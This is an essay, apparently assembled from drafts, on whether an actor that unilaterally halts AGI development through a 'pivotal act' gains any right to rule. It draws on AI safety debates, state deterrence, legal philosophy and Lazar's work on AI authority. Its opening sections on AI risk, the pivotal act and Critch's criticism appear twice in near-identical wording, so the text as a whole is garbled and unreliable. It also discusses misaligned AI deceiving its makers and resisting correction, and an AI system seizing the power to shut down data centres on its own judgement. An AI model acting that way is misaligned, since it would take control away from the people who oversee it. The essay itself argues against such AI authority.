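# Justified action and legitimate authority in decisive interventions against AGI

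## What is a decisive intervention against AGI, and what is in question?

A decisive intervention against artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an act that stops everyone from building AGI, either permanently or for a long time, including those who did not agree to stop. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has attempted such an intervention. AI safety researchers have debated the idea for years as a "pivotal act", and strategists now discuss a version in which states stop one another from building AGI. Most of the debate is about whether the act would work and whether planning for it makes the world more dangerous. The question here is whether someone who stopped AGI alone and without authorization, and was right to do so, would then have any right to be obeyed.

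### Why anyone would want to stop everyone

People fear AGI mainly because of what may come soon after it. An AGI could do AI research, its successors could do that research better, and repeating this might lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains why control might fail at that point. Developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour. They can see what a system does but mostly do not know why it does it, and many different goals would produce the same good conduct in training. Outside training, those goals may conflict with the developers' own. Almost any goal is also easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so a system with the wrong goals would have reason to deceive its makers and resist correction. It could harm people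 without being hostile to them, simply because they were in the way.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that engineers usually learn from their failures, but the first serious failure with superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it.

It is hard to say how many experts share the worry. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts who put even odds on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many forecasters now expect AGI much sooner. Forty per cent of AI researchers in the survey saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, though that forecast is about a kind of behaviour, not extinction. The same paper quotes the researcher Rose Hadshar, who concluded in 2023 that nobody could be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

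Someone who accepts the worry still needs a reason to stop everyone, rather than only the worst offender or their own company. Yudkowsky's reason is that partial efforts do not reduce the danger proportionally. If one country closes its data centres, he argues, a superintelligence built abroad will still kill that country's citizens, and if one researcher or executive quits, another will take their place. Shutting down five per cent of AI research would slightly delay the catastrophe, but it would not save five per cent of the people.

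There is also reason to doubt that the parties will stop by themselves. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the American research institute RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that choose simultaneously between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less into reducing risk. Exactly one country will build AGI, with one positive payoff for that country and another for its rival. Each country's chance of being first depends on both countries' choices. When being first is worth more than the perceived risks of haste, countries tend to accelerate. When the perceived risks are greater, they may still accelerate, although cooperation becomes more stable. The countries can end up in a position where either would lose by changing course alone, though both would gain by changing together.

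The model helps to explain why voluntary restraint is difficult. However, it assumes that AGI is certain to arrive, so halting is not an available move. It also does not support the idea behind the pivotal act, which is that a third party should take the choice away from both players.

### The pivotal act and its critics

In the AI safety community, a pivotal act is a single act that removes the danger of others building unsafe AGI. People often imagine one team doing it with its own AGI. The stock example, from Yudkowsky, is burning all GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI. In his essay *AGI Ruin*, in a passage that Andrew Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) reproduces, he argued that no weak act would suffice, because an AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to prevent every other group from building a dangerous one within a year or so. By his argument,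 burning all GPUs would stop those groups, but using a chatbot to raise the level of public debate would not.

Yudkowsky offered this as an example, not a plan. He called it unrealistic and said he used it for that reason, so that he could explain to anyone it upset why nobody would do that particular thing. In a reply to Critch's post, he added that proposals sound less frightening when they are vague, and that he had wanted to be frank that acts of this sort are frightening.

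The example is also incomplete, because factories would make more chips. For the halt to last, somebody would have to prevent the rebuilding in every country, against governments that now had good reason to regard the team as an enemy. That effort would take much longer than the original act and would look a good deal like governing.

Critch, an AI researcher, had already attacked the whole way of thinking two months earlier, in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He reconstructs the argument he kept hearing as follows:

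1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully with human values.
2. If the first group to build AGI builds it safely but lets other projects continue, one of those projects will probably build an unsafe one.
3. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware.

Critch accepts the two premises, except that he would say "the world", not "the group", lets the projects continue. He denies that the conclusion follows. A company on the way to AGI will probably develop other startling capabilities first. It can show them to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger, and those outsiders can help bring in regulation. The premises do not require one company to do all the work or make all the judgement calls.

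He also thinks that the intention does damage before anyone acts on it. A team willing to shut down its competitors by force will distrust its neighbours, and later its own new recruits. If the team ever holds a powerful technology, it will feel pressed to use it quickly, before rivals can respond. As staff change jobs and talk, other laboratories will learn that someone is prepared to invade their property, and they will race harder and take more risks.

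Critch agrees that humanity should have some means of shutting down runaway AI in an emergency, but rejects the idea that AGI developers should prepare it. This is the part of the post that matters most for questions of authority, though his reasons are still about consequences: the intervention might go wrong, the AGI carrying it out might be deceptive, and rivals would be alarmed. A reader could accept all these reasons and still think that a laboratory that had never planned a pivotal act would be right to prevent a catastrophe if it found itself able to.

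One commenter on the post thought Critch had misdescribed his opponents, who were just more pessimistic than he was about gathering evidence and getting global institutions to act, and had not committed a fallacy. In the commenter's view, telling such people that the job belongs to the United Nations does little good if nobody can persuade the United Nations to care. This seems a fair account of where the two sides disagree. If institutions would respond in time, the unilateral act would be unnecessary, and even its defenders would lose most of their case.

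Critch's second post proposes that many parties, rather than one, might bring about a pivotal outcome, meaning a large change that puts humanity on a safer path. If a single institution imposed a worldwide defence against rogue AI, that would be a pivotal act. If several states and companies each set up part of it in their own jurisdictions, that would be what he calls a pivotal process. Critch does not predict that humanity will manage this, but he argues that a process is safer, because the change arrives in pieces, and easier, because no single institution alarms the others by trying to remake the world. Yudkowsky replied that the defence Critch had sketched would itself require somebody to monitor every computer on Earth, and he asked what would happen to countries that refused. I think the objection applies to any such scheme, because spreading an act over many parties reduces the number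 of people it coerces but still leaves those who never joined.

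## What is a decisive intervention against AGI, and what is in question?

A decisive intervention against artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an act that stops everyone from building AGI, permanently or for a long time, including those who did not agree to stop. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. AI safety researchers have argued about such interventions for years under the name "pivotal act", and strategists now discuss a version in which states intervene against one another. Most of that argument is about whether the act would work and whether planning for it makes the world more dangerous. The question here is whether someone who stopped AGI alone and without authorization, and was right to do so, would then have any right to be obeyed.

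### Why anyone would want to stop everyone

People fear AGI less for itself than for what may come soon after it. An AGI could do AI research, its successors could do that research better, and this process might end in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human being. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain why control might fail at that point. Developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour. They can see what a system does but mostly do not know why, and many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training. Outside training, those goals may turn out to differ from the developers' own. Almost any goal is also easier to reach if the system has more resources and stays switched on, so a system with the wrong goals would have reason to deceive its makers and resist correction. It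 might harm people without being hostile to them, simply because they were in the way.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that engineers usually learn from their failures, but that the first serious failure with superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it.

It is hard to say how many experts share the worry. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts who put even odds on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and many now expect AGI within a decade. Forty per cent of AI researchers in the survey saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, though this is a forecast about behaviour, not extinction. The same paper quotes the researcher Rose Hadshar, who concluded in 2023 that it was hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

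Someone who accepts the worry still needs a reason to stop every developer rather than only the most reckless one. Yudkowsky's reason is that partial efforts do not reduce the danger proportionally. If one country closes its data centres, he argues, a superintelligence built abroad would still kill that country's citizens. If one researcher or executive quits, another takes their place. Shutting down five per cent of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save five per cent of people.

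There is also reason to doubt that the parties will stop by themselves. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the American research institute RAND, models two countries that choose simultaneously between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less into reducing risk. Exactly one of them will build AGI, and each country's chance of being the one depends on what both have chosen. Both the country that builds it and the one that doesn't receive a positive payoff. When the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risks of haste, the countries are more likely to accelerate. When the perceived risks exceed the benefit, cooperation becomes more stable, but the countries may still accelerate. They can end up stuck in a position where either would lose by changing course alone, though both would gain by changing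 together.

In that model, AGI is certain to arrive, so halting is not an available move. The model helps explain why voluntary restraint is difficult, but it does not support the idea behind the pivotal act, which is that a third party should take the choice away from both players.

### The pivotal act and its critics

In the AI safety community, a pivotal act is a single act that removes the danger of others building unsafe AGI. People often imagine one team doing it with its own AGI. The usual example, from Yudkowsky, is burning all GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI. In his essay *AGI Ruin* (quoted in Andrew Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, 2022), he argued that no weak act would suffice, because an AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to keep every other group from building a dangerous one. He argued that burning all GPUs would stop the others,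 but using a chatbot to raise the level of public debate would not.

Yudkowsky offered this as an example, not a plan. He said he used it because it was unrealistic, so he could explain to anyone it upset why nobody would do that particular thing. In a reply to Critch's post, he added that proposals sound less scary when they are vague, and that he had wanted to be frank that acts of this sort are scary.

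The example is also incomplete, because factories would make more chips. For the halt to last, somebody would have to prevent rebuilding in every country, against governments that now had every reason to regard the team as an enemy. That effort would take much longer than the original act and would look a good deal like governing.

Critch, an AI researcher, had attacked the whole way of thinking two months before that exchange, in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He reconstructs the argument he kept hearing roughly as follows:

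1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully with human values.
2. If the first group to build AGI builds it safely but lets other projects continue, one of those projects will probably build an unsafe one.
3. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware.

Critch accepts both premises, except that he would say "the world", not "the group", lets the projects continue. He denies that the conclusion follows. A company on the way to AGI will probably develop other startling capabilities first. It can show them to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger, and those outsiders can help bring in regulation. The premises don't require one company to do all the work or make all the judgement calls.

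He also thinks the intention does damage before anyone acts on it. A team willing to shut down its competitors by force will distrust its neighbours, and later its own new recruits. If the team ever holds a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it before rivals can respond. Staff also change jobs and talk, so other laboratories will learn that someone is prepared to invade their property, and they will race harder and take more risks.

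In the last part of the post, which matters most for questions of authority, Critch agrees that humanity should have some means of shutting down runaway AI in an emergency, but says AGI developers should not be the ones to prepare it. His reasons are still about consequences: the intervention might go wrong, the AGI carrying it out might be deceptive, and rivals would be frightened. Someone could accept all these reasons and still think that a laboratory that had never planned a pivotal act would be right to prevent a catastrophe if it found itself able to.

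A commenter on the post thought Critch had misdescribed his opponents. In the commenter's view, they had committed no fallacy and were just more pessimistic than he was about gathering evidence and moving global institutions. Telling such pessimists that the job belongs to the United Nations does little good if nobody can persuade the United Nations to care. This seems a fair account of where the two sides disagree. If institutions would respond in time, the unilateral act is unnecessary, and its defenders lose most of their case.

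Critch's second post offers what he calls a pivotal process as an alternative to a pivotal act. Either could bring about a pivotal outcome, a large change that puts humanity on a safer path. If a single institution imposed a worldwide defence against rogue AI, that would be a pivotal act; in a pivotal process, several states and companies would each set up part of it. Critch argues that a process is safer, because the change arrives in pieces, and easier, because no one institution alarms the rest by trying to remake the world. He does not predict that humanity will manage it. Yudkowsky replied that the defence Critch had sketched would itself involve monitoring every computer in the world, and asked what violence would be used against countries that refused. The objection has force, because those who refuse to join a shared process still live under somebody else's decision, even if the process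 coerces fewer people than a solitary act.

By 2026 Yudkowsky was arguing for an international treaty. He describes lawful force as coming from a few known sources whose rules people can learn, so that they can avoid having it used against them. Unlawful violence is not predictable in this way, and he thinks people would be right to fear it. His main argument against it is that it would not work, since an attack on one company leaves all the others running. This argument rules out a lone attack, but it does not apply to an actor who could stop everyone at once.

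### Would states do it?

States come closest to being such actors. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state close to superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it loses control of the AI, which would endanger everyone, or keeps control, which may let it dominate everyone else. The rivals therefore have reason to disable the project before it is complete, and a state that expects this has reason not to make the attempt. This arrangement requires a shared understanding of the situation, but no long treaty negotiation. The hope is that the resulting stalemate postpones superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are skeptical of a voluntary moratorium, because militaries want the same capabilities that would trigger the pause and nobody could verify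 that the other side had stopped.

A state that makes this threat claims no right to govern its rival. It warns of serious consequences for defiance without claiming that the rival has a duty to comply, and the rival may make the same threat in return. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the threat also gives states leverage to demand inspections of each other's projects. Leverage is not authority, but a state that uses it to obtain regular inspections has begun to move from stopping a project towards supervising one.

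Some people doubt the scheme. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review from the policy institute IAPS, lists the premises the scheme depends on and gives reasons for and against each. One premise is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. A government that did not expect this would have much less reason to strike.

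In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, another RAND study, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. They found that states would be more likely to start a preventive war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The more likely attacker is therefore a state defending its own lead, which would have good reason to describe itself as a rescuer. The newsletter Import AI concluded from a later version of the study that informing leaders about powerful AI carries its own risk, because the danger of attack grows as their belief in it becomes firmer.

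Rendall and colleagues are also doubtful, because policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme, and the two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Yet they point out that the United States was willing to run the risk of nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and they think either country might do the same to keep its rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves at explosive speed.

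Data centres are already military targets in ordinary warfare. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), reports that drones struck three Amazon data centres in the Gulf on 1 March 2026, the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres. The strikes were part of a regional war, so they are evidence that belligerents will attack computing facilities, but not that anyone would do so to stop AGI.

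### The running case

A hypothetical case can set aside disputes about the facts. One actor has strong evidence that a rival is weeks away from an AGI that nobody will be able to control. There is no time to persuade the rival or get a decision from any international body, so the actor halts every large AI training run in the world. Nobody dies, but companies and governments lose a great deal of money and work, and most of them had not agreed to any halt. The actor can now keep the halt in place and must decide what to do next.

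Four moves are open to it, and each needs its own justification:

- to stop, which means halting the training runs now under way;
- to enforce, which means compelling or punishing those who try to start again;
- to sustain, which means keeping the halt in force for years, after the original emergency has passed;
- to extend, which means applying it to matters outside that emergency, such as harmless smaller models or other technologies.

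The case for stopping depends least on who acts, because the danger and the losses are the same for any actor. But a company that halts its rivals also removes its competitors, so its evidence deserves closer scrutiny. A state that halts work abroad intrudes on another state and may start a war. If an AI system intervenes, that might itself be the loss of control that people fear, and they may have no way to check its reasons.

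The actors differ more sharply in their means and authority to enforce a halt. A state has courts, police and some claim to the obedience of its residents, though ordinarily not of foreigners. A company can hold people to the contracts they have signed. An AI system has no recognized office and no settled way of being held accountable. These differences matter more each year the halt continues, because voters can replace a government and shareholders can replace a board, while an AI system might remain in place. Any of the three would need a justification beyond the original emergency to extend the halt.

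### Three questions, and a gas leak

Critch's first post originally referred to "legitimate" global regulatory efforts. A reader objected that the word fails to distinguish between complaints that something does not work, that it has bad side effects, and that a regulator has not approved it. Critch agreed and changed the phrase to refer to a broader base of consensual actors. The reader was right, and any discussion of the running case risks the same confusion, because the word covers at least three separate questions.

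A decisive intervention raises three questions. The first is whether the act was permissible, which depends on how bad the danger was, how good the evidence was, what else would have averted the danger, and what other people lost because of the halt. The second is whether this actor was entitled to be the one who did it. Philosophers call this standing, and an act can be well worth doing even when it is someone else's job. The third is whether the actor may now rule. A right to rule is a moral right to impose binding duties on others, to have those duties obeyed and to enforce them, so it goes well beyond permission to act.

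An ordinary rescue shows how the answers can differ. A man smells gas outside a neighbour's flat and nobody answers the bell. He breaks the door, turns off the stove and opens the windows. Breaking in was permissible because an explosion could have killed people in the building. Whether he was entitled to be the one who did it depends on who else was there. If the caretaker was beside him with a key and about to go in, someone should have entered, but it should have been the caretaker. Suppose instead that there was no caretaker, so the man was entitled to break in. The next morning he asks for a copy of the key, says he will inspect the stove every evening, and forbids the neighbour to fry anything. She has no duty to obey him, even if she owes him thanks for the rescue.

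The comparison with the neighbour is imperfect, because her gas was gone within the hour, whereas the danger of AGI returns whenever somebody rebuilds it. The actor who stopped AGI therefore has a reason to stay that the man on the landing never had, and any serious argument for letting that actor rule has to start from that reason.

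## What does a right to rule add to a permission to act?

The man who broke down his neighbour's door acted rightly, but she has no duty to give him a key. Saying that he had a right to enter but has no right to come back is imprecise, because people use "right" to mean being free to do something, being owed something or being in charge. In the 1910s the American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld distinguished four relations that lawyers had conflated under that word. Philosophers now use his scheme for moral rights as well as legal ones.

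### Hohfeld's four relations

Each relation has two ends. Whatever one person has, somebody else has or lacks something that matches it.

- A claim matches a duty. Ana lends Ben her bicycle until Friday, so she has a claim to get it back on Friday and he has a duty to return it.
- A liberty matches the absence of a claim. Two boxers in a ring are each at liberty to hit the other, and neither has a claim that the other hold back.
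- A power matches a liability. Ana can sell the bicycle to Carla while Ben still has it, and Ben must then return it to Carla. Ben's "liability" means only that Ana can change what he owes, not that he is at fault.
- An immunity matches a disability. Ben cannot sell the bicycle. If he signs it over to a stranger, it is still Ana's, because he has no power to change her position.

A permission is a liberty. Claims and liberties concern what people must or may do, while powers and immunities concern who can change that. Jiafeng Zhu (2012), in *Legitimacy as a Mere Moral Power?*, stresses that none of the four entails any other. He imagines a legitimate democracy that passes a slightly unjust law taxing cats more heavily than dogs. The legislature had a duty not to pass the law, so it had no liberty to pass it. Yet the law may still bind citizens because democratic decisions carry moral weight,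 so the legislature can have a power without a permission. In the running case, the actor has a permission but, so far, no power to change what others must or may do.

The difference between a permission to act and a right to rule matters once somebody objects. Suppose an engineer at one of the halted companies starts repairing the training run. The actor's permission to halt the run does not make the repair wrong, just as one boxer's liberty to punch does not oblige the other to stand still. The engineer may have excellent reasons to leave the run alone, chiefly that finishing it could kill people. But those reasons come from the danger, and would be the same if a power cut had stopped the machines.

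| What the actor wants to do | What it has with only a permission | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the training runs | A liberty to halt them, so the companies have no claim that it refrain | Nothing more |
| Command companies not to restart | It can ask, warn or advise, but its order creates no new duty | A power to impose duties and a claim to have companies comply |
| Punish a company that restarts | Nothing, because a permission to halt machines is not a permission to impose penalties | A separate liberty to punish and, if the offence is disobedience, the power to make the rule |
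| Keep others from obstructing the halt | No claim, so others have no duty to the actor to stay out of the way | A claim against interference |
| Keep others from overruling it | No protection, so a court or government with authority over it may still forbid the halt | An immunity, so that nobody else can change or cancel its rights |

The last two rows are easy to confuse because "immune from interference" can mean either. A company that cuts the actor's cables obstructs the halt without changing anyone's rights, whereas a legitimate court that orders the actor to stop changes those rights even if it does nothing to physically obstruct the halt.

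### Three accounts of the right to rule

Philosophers disagree about how many of these items a right to rule contains. *Justification and Legitimacy* (A. John Simmons, 1999) gives the fullest list. It defines a state's legitimacy as a complex moral right to be the only party that imposes binding duties on its subjects, to have them comply and to use coercion to enforce those duties. In Hohfeld's terms, this combines a power to create duties, a claim to obedience and a liberty to use force. Because the right is exclusive, it also includes a claim that nobody else try to rule the same people.

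Simmons distinguishes legitimacy from justification, which he treats as an answer to objections. To justify an act is to show that it is morally acceptable on balance, even if something in it would ordinarily be wrong. On a theory that judges acts by total welfare, for example, a person may be justified in pushing a drowning swimmer away from an overloaded lifeboat. To justify the state is to show, against the anarchist, that some achievable kind of state is morally acceptable and better than having none. Legitimacy depends instead on a particular state's actual history with each of its subjects. Following John Locke, Simmons holds that this history must normally include the subject's free consent. A state can therefore have authority over some residents but not others.

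Simmons illustrates the difference with Robert Nozick's minimal state, which protects people and does not redistribute their property. Nozick argued that such a state could arise without violating anyone's rights. But on Simmons's reading, if somebody imposed a minimal state on a population entirely by force, it would have no more right to enforce justice than a group of its own subjects would. It would be a justifiable kind of state, but it would not be legitimate.

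On this account, a justified act can affect many parties over whom the actor has no authority. The actor in the running case might have been right to halt every training run and still have authority only over the few companies that had agreed to a halt, and only on the terms they had accepted.

The gratitude of people saved from a catastrophe would not give their rescuer a right to rule them. Many social scientists, following Max Weber, call a regime legitimate when its subjects believe that it is, and grateful survivors might well believe this of their rescuer. Simmons replies that, on this definition, a state could make itself legitimate by indoctrinating its subjects. He thinks social scientists can properly study such beliefs to help explain why people comply, but that the beliefs do not give anyone a right to that compliance.

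Robert Ladenson's account is much thinner. He calls the right to rule a "justification right". A government has this right over people if it is justified in coercing them. By itself, the right implies nothing about whether they have a duty to comply with the law. Christopher Wellman, whom Simmons groups with Ladenson, similarly uses legitimacy to explain why a state may punish people within its borders, and treats political obligation as a separate matter.

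On Ladenson's account, a right to rule adds almost nothing to a permission to act. If the actor was justified in halting the training runs by force, then it had, for that use of force, all the right that Ladenson thinks a ruler has. It would still need a justification for each further use of force, so a permission to halt machines in an emergency would not cover ten years of inspections. But it would not need a different kind of right. Oddly, because a justification right imposes no duties on anyone, two rivals could both be entitled to coerce the same people, with neither obliged to give way.

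The legal philosopher Joseph Raz objected that this confuses authority with justified force. Someone who locks up people with a dangerous infectious disease to protect the public may be justified, but he does not exercise authority over them. Exercising authority means telling people what to do and expecting them to do it because one said so, which makes sense only if they have some duty to listen. The running case is very similar to his example, since disabling a data centre works whether or not anyone inside is listening. Zhu also cites Raz and Simmons for the complaint that a mere liberty to coerce does not connect particular subjects to a particular authority, so a dangerous person whom anyone may restrain does not become the subject of whoever restrains him.

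Defenders of Ladenson's view can accept the example and reply that justified coercion is all that governments ever have, whatever they claim. This position is coherent, but it requires giving up the ordinary belief that an official's instruction can itself be a reason to do something.

### Applbaum's middle position

Arthur Applbaum (2010), in *Legitimacy without the Duty to Obey*, proposed a view between these two. He described legitimacy as a moral power, matched by a liability in the people subject to it. A legitimate government can change their moral situation by making law, but they do not necessarily have a moral duty to obey that law. Many philosophers thought that a duty to obey was part of the meaning of "legitimacy", so Applbaum argued only that his view is possible, though he also believed it.

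A driver who does 40 miles an hour on an empty road with a limit of 35 may have done nothing morally wrong, but if the police fine her, she should pay, and she cannot complain that the fine is an abuse of power. Similarly, a protester who engages in civil disobedience may be right to break the law even though the state may be within its rights to punish her. As David Lefkowitz explains in his review of Applbaum's book *Legitimacy* (2019), Applbaum thinks his view makes better sense of such cases than a general duty to obey does.

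Suppose the actor who stopped AGI had a power of this kind and announced fines for restarting. A company with a harmless project might be morally free to go ahead, but it could not rightly call the fine a usurpation, as it could if the actor had only a permission to halt the runs. So on Applbaum's account, authority still adds something to a permission to act, though less than on Simmons's. The actor would also have trouble gaining that authority under Applbaum's own theory of what makes power legitimate. In the book he argues that a government is legitimate only if it protects its subjects' freedom over time and counts them as members of a group that governs itself. But the companies and populations under a worldwide halt would have no part in the actor's decisions.

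Applbaum uses this view to defend some human rights interventions that violate legitimate international law. By the same reasoning, someone might be justified in stopping AGI and still be liable to punishment by the courts whose law they broke. Those courts, rather than the person who intervened, would hold the authority.

Zhu argues that the account assumes more than a power. Applbaum had written that even a simple permission brings with it some duty of non-interference, because otherwise the permission would be futile. If this were true, permission to stop AGI would already include some authority over everyone else. Zhu answers with the example of boxers, who may hit each other but have no duty to let the other's punches land. Where others do have a duty not to interfere, the actor must have a claim as well as a liberty, and that claim needs a separate argument. Zhu seems to be right. In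 the running case the argument is not hard to find, since obstructing the halt could lead to deaths, but the resulting claim protects only the halt and gives the actor no power to issue orders.

Lefkowitz asks what a citizen should make of a law that gives her no duty. He suspects that she has only a prudential reason to comply, which is to avoid getting caught, and that Applbaum's rulers govern by setting incentives. He also suggests that the traditional view could handle civil disobedience by making the duty disjunctive, so that citizens must either obey or disobey with suitable restraint. His worry about incentives has some force for an actor enforcing a halt. If the actor's fines only put a price on restarting, it is hard to distinguish its government from the threats that rival states might make under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

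Kjartan Mikalsen made a more basic criticism in 2024, and Applbaum replied in *Legitimacy Revisited* (2024). Mikalsen argued that working out what a right to rule implies requires looking at the moral argument meant to justify it, as well as analysing the concept. In his view, Applbaum's argument about free citizens who govern themselves together supports a duty to obey. The protester does not undermine this conclusion, he argued, because the duty she breaks is only presumptive and other reasons can defeat it.

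Applbaum replied that analysis may have substantive implications, as long as it does not close open moral questions too early. He also maintained that his explanation of civil disobedience is clearer than Mikalsen's. He conceded that his own theory ordinarily supports a duty to obey, but he saw it as an advantage that his concept of legitimacy also fits theories that disagree with his. If his theory ordinarily supports that duty, he and Mikalsen mostly disagree about whether the duty is part of the definition of legitimacy or follows from the theory.

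In the reply, Applbaum also insists on a distinction between "felicitous moral power" and "justified causal power". The philosopher J. L. Austin called an utterance felicitous when it does what it is supposed to do, as when a registrar pronounces a couple married. The same words from a passer-by would not marry them. Someone can be fully justified in shutting down a training run, which is a use of causal power. If they then announce that nobody may start another, they are attempting to use moral power, and the success of the shutdown does not make the announcement felicitous.

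### What they still disagree about

Much of this dispute is about the word "legitimacy". Simmons says it does not matter whether people use the word for the thing he describes, as long as they recognize the distinction. If everyone spoke only of permissions to coerce, powers to change what others owe, and claims to obedience, Simmons and Ladenson could agree that the actor in the running case had permission to use force and that this permission did not give it a claim to obedience.

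Philosophers disagree about whether the reasons that justify coercion can also create a duty to obey. Simmons thinks good results alone cannot create one, while Immanuel Kant thought necessity could. In Simmons's summary, Kant argued that nobody can securely enjoy rights without a common coercive law, so everybody has an obligation to live under one, whether or not they have consented. Simmons objects that an obligation to join some civil society is not yet an obligation to obey the particular state that claims you. The objection is stronger against an actor who stopped AGI. Even if somebody has to police the halt and everyone has to accept some police, it doesn't follow that this actor should be the one to do it.

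The other open question is whether a mistaken order binds people. *Farewell to Political Obligation* (Zhu, 2017) describes the traditional view that the duty to obey the law is largely independent of its content. Suppose the actor orders a hospital to stop training a small model that reads X-rays, wrongly thinking the model is dangerous. If the actor has only a permission to avert danger, the order gives the hospital no moral reason to stop, but if the actor has authority in the traditional sense, the hospital has some duty to comply despite the mistake.

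A duty to obey need not be absolute. In his 2012 paper, Zhu describes a nurse whose doctor has ordered an injection. She finds new symptoms that contradict the diagnosis, so she reports back instead of giving the injection. The order no longer binds her, but the doctor still has authority over her. That paper defended the duty to obey against Applbaum, but by 2017 Zhu was defending a "permissive" conception of legitimacy himself, which suggests how unsettled the question is.

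### When the actor is an AI system

The philosopher Seth Lazar applies similar distinctions to AI. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022), he starts from the thought that any power of some people over others is presumptively objectionable, because it puts freedom, equal standing and collective self-determination at risk. To answer the objection fully, those who hold power must meet three standards:

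- substantive justification, which concerns what they use the power for;
- procedural legitimacy, which concerns how they use it, including whether they follow rules that people can know in advance and whether people can contest their decisions and remove them;
- proper authority, which concerns who uses it, and whether they have the right to.

Simmons's "legitimacy" is closest to what Lazar calls authority, while Lazar uses "legitimacy" for the procedures by which power is used. He grounds the authority to govern in democratic authorization. He says that someone who uses power wisely and in the right way may have a strong claim to authority, but also needs at least a licence from the political community.

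*Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) discusses contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic. Apple and Google controlled the technology that tracing apps needed to work well on phones. They chose a design that protected privacy but could not support manual contact tracing. Lazar sets aside whether they struck the right balance. He thinks the public health authorities of democracies, not two companies, had the authority to decide.

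The actor in the running case has at best met the standard of substantive justification. It acted without published rules or any means of appeal, and nobody had authorized it. These failings do not show that it should have left the danger unchecked. Lazar accepts that a good enough end can override the objections to unauthorized power, provided nobody could achieve something comparable by less objectionable means. He thinks a moral residue remains even then.

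If the actor uses an AI system, it matters who is exercising the power. Lazar suggests that a system very likely has power over people when it can substantially affect them, could have done otherwise and is not under another agent's effective control. A system that shuts down data centres on its makers' instructions is their tool, so the questions about authority concern the makers. But if the system itself decides to shut down the data centres, it is exercising its own power.

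Lazar thinks it extremely unlikely that such a system could be a justified authority. A people governed by an AI system would hardly be governing itself, and a society that handed important decisions to one might no longer be a society of equals. Nobody can predict exactly what these systems will do, so people's freedom would be at risk. The systems are also hard to understand, which makes it difficult for the public to tell whether they are using power properly. These doubts apply even to a system whose values match ours, because alignment concerns only what the power is used for. Lazar concludes that researchers should aim to prevent the deployment of all-powerful AI systems rather than to make them reliably benevolent. This counts against preparing a pivotal act with such a system, even a perfectly aligned one.

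Better science might answer some of these doubts by making AI systems more predictable and easier to understand, but it would not by itself make their decisions ours. Lazar's own account still leaves room for a democratic public to vote to let an AI system police a halt, with narrow limits and a way to dismiss it. He could reply that the public would still be giving up part of its self-government, but people also give up some of it when they appoint judges. The vote would matter more than the quality of the system, and an AI system that acted alone would not have that approval.

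Even if only the accuracy of the system's judgement matters in an emergency, as a defender might argue, acting on that judgement can remove the chance to check it. Lazar considers a related objection about medicine, that most patients would take a treatment that works over one that doctors can explain. He answers that doctors can test the treatment in trials, and that patients usually have good reason to trust them. But if a judge keeps a defendant in custody because an algorithm predicts that he will offend again, nobody can observe what he would have done if released. Likewise, after a halt the rival's AGI never runs, so people deciding whether to leave the AI system in charge would have to rely on evidence from before the halt, some of which the system itself might have supplied.

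## Can an actor without authority be justified in stopping AGI?

Simmons thinks someone with no right to rule can still act rightly. At the end of his 1999 paper, he adds a third question to the two he has already separated, which is whether a particular act was justified. A government may be justified in doing something even if it is illegitimate and ought not to exist, "simply because anyone would be justified in so acting". In his view, the government of Nazi Germany was right to prohibit rape and punish rapists, even though its subjects might have been better off with no state at all. Anyone may restrain a would-be rapist. In a crisis, anyone may push a drowning swimmer away from an overloaded lifeboat, even with no special authority to decide such things.

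The actor's lack of authority in the running case makes halting the training runs harder to justify, but it does not show that halting them was wrong. Simmons notes that a state can justify treating people more restrictively if it has legitimate authority over them, and that those people can justify less resistance. A company that had signed an inspection agreement would have less to complain about when the inspectors halted its work than a company that had agreed to nothing. An actor without authority has to rely on reasons that would justify anyone else in doing the same thing equally well.

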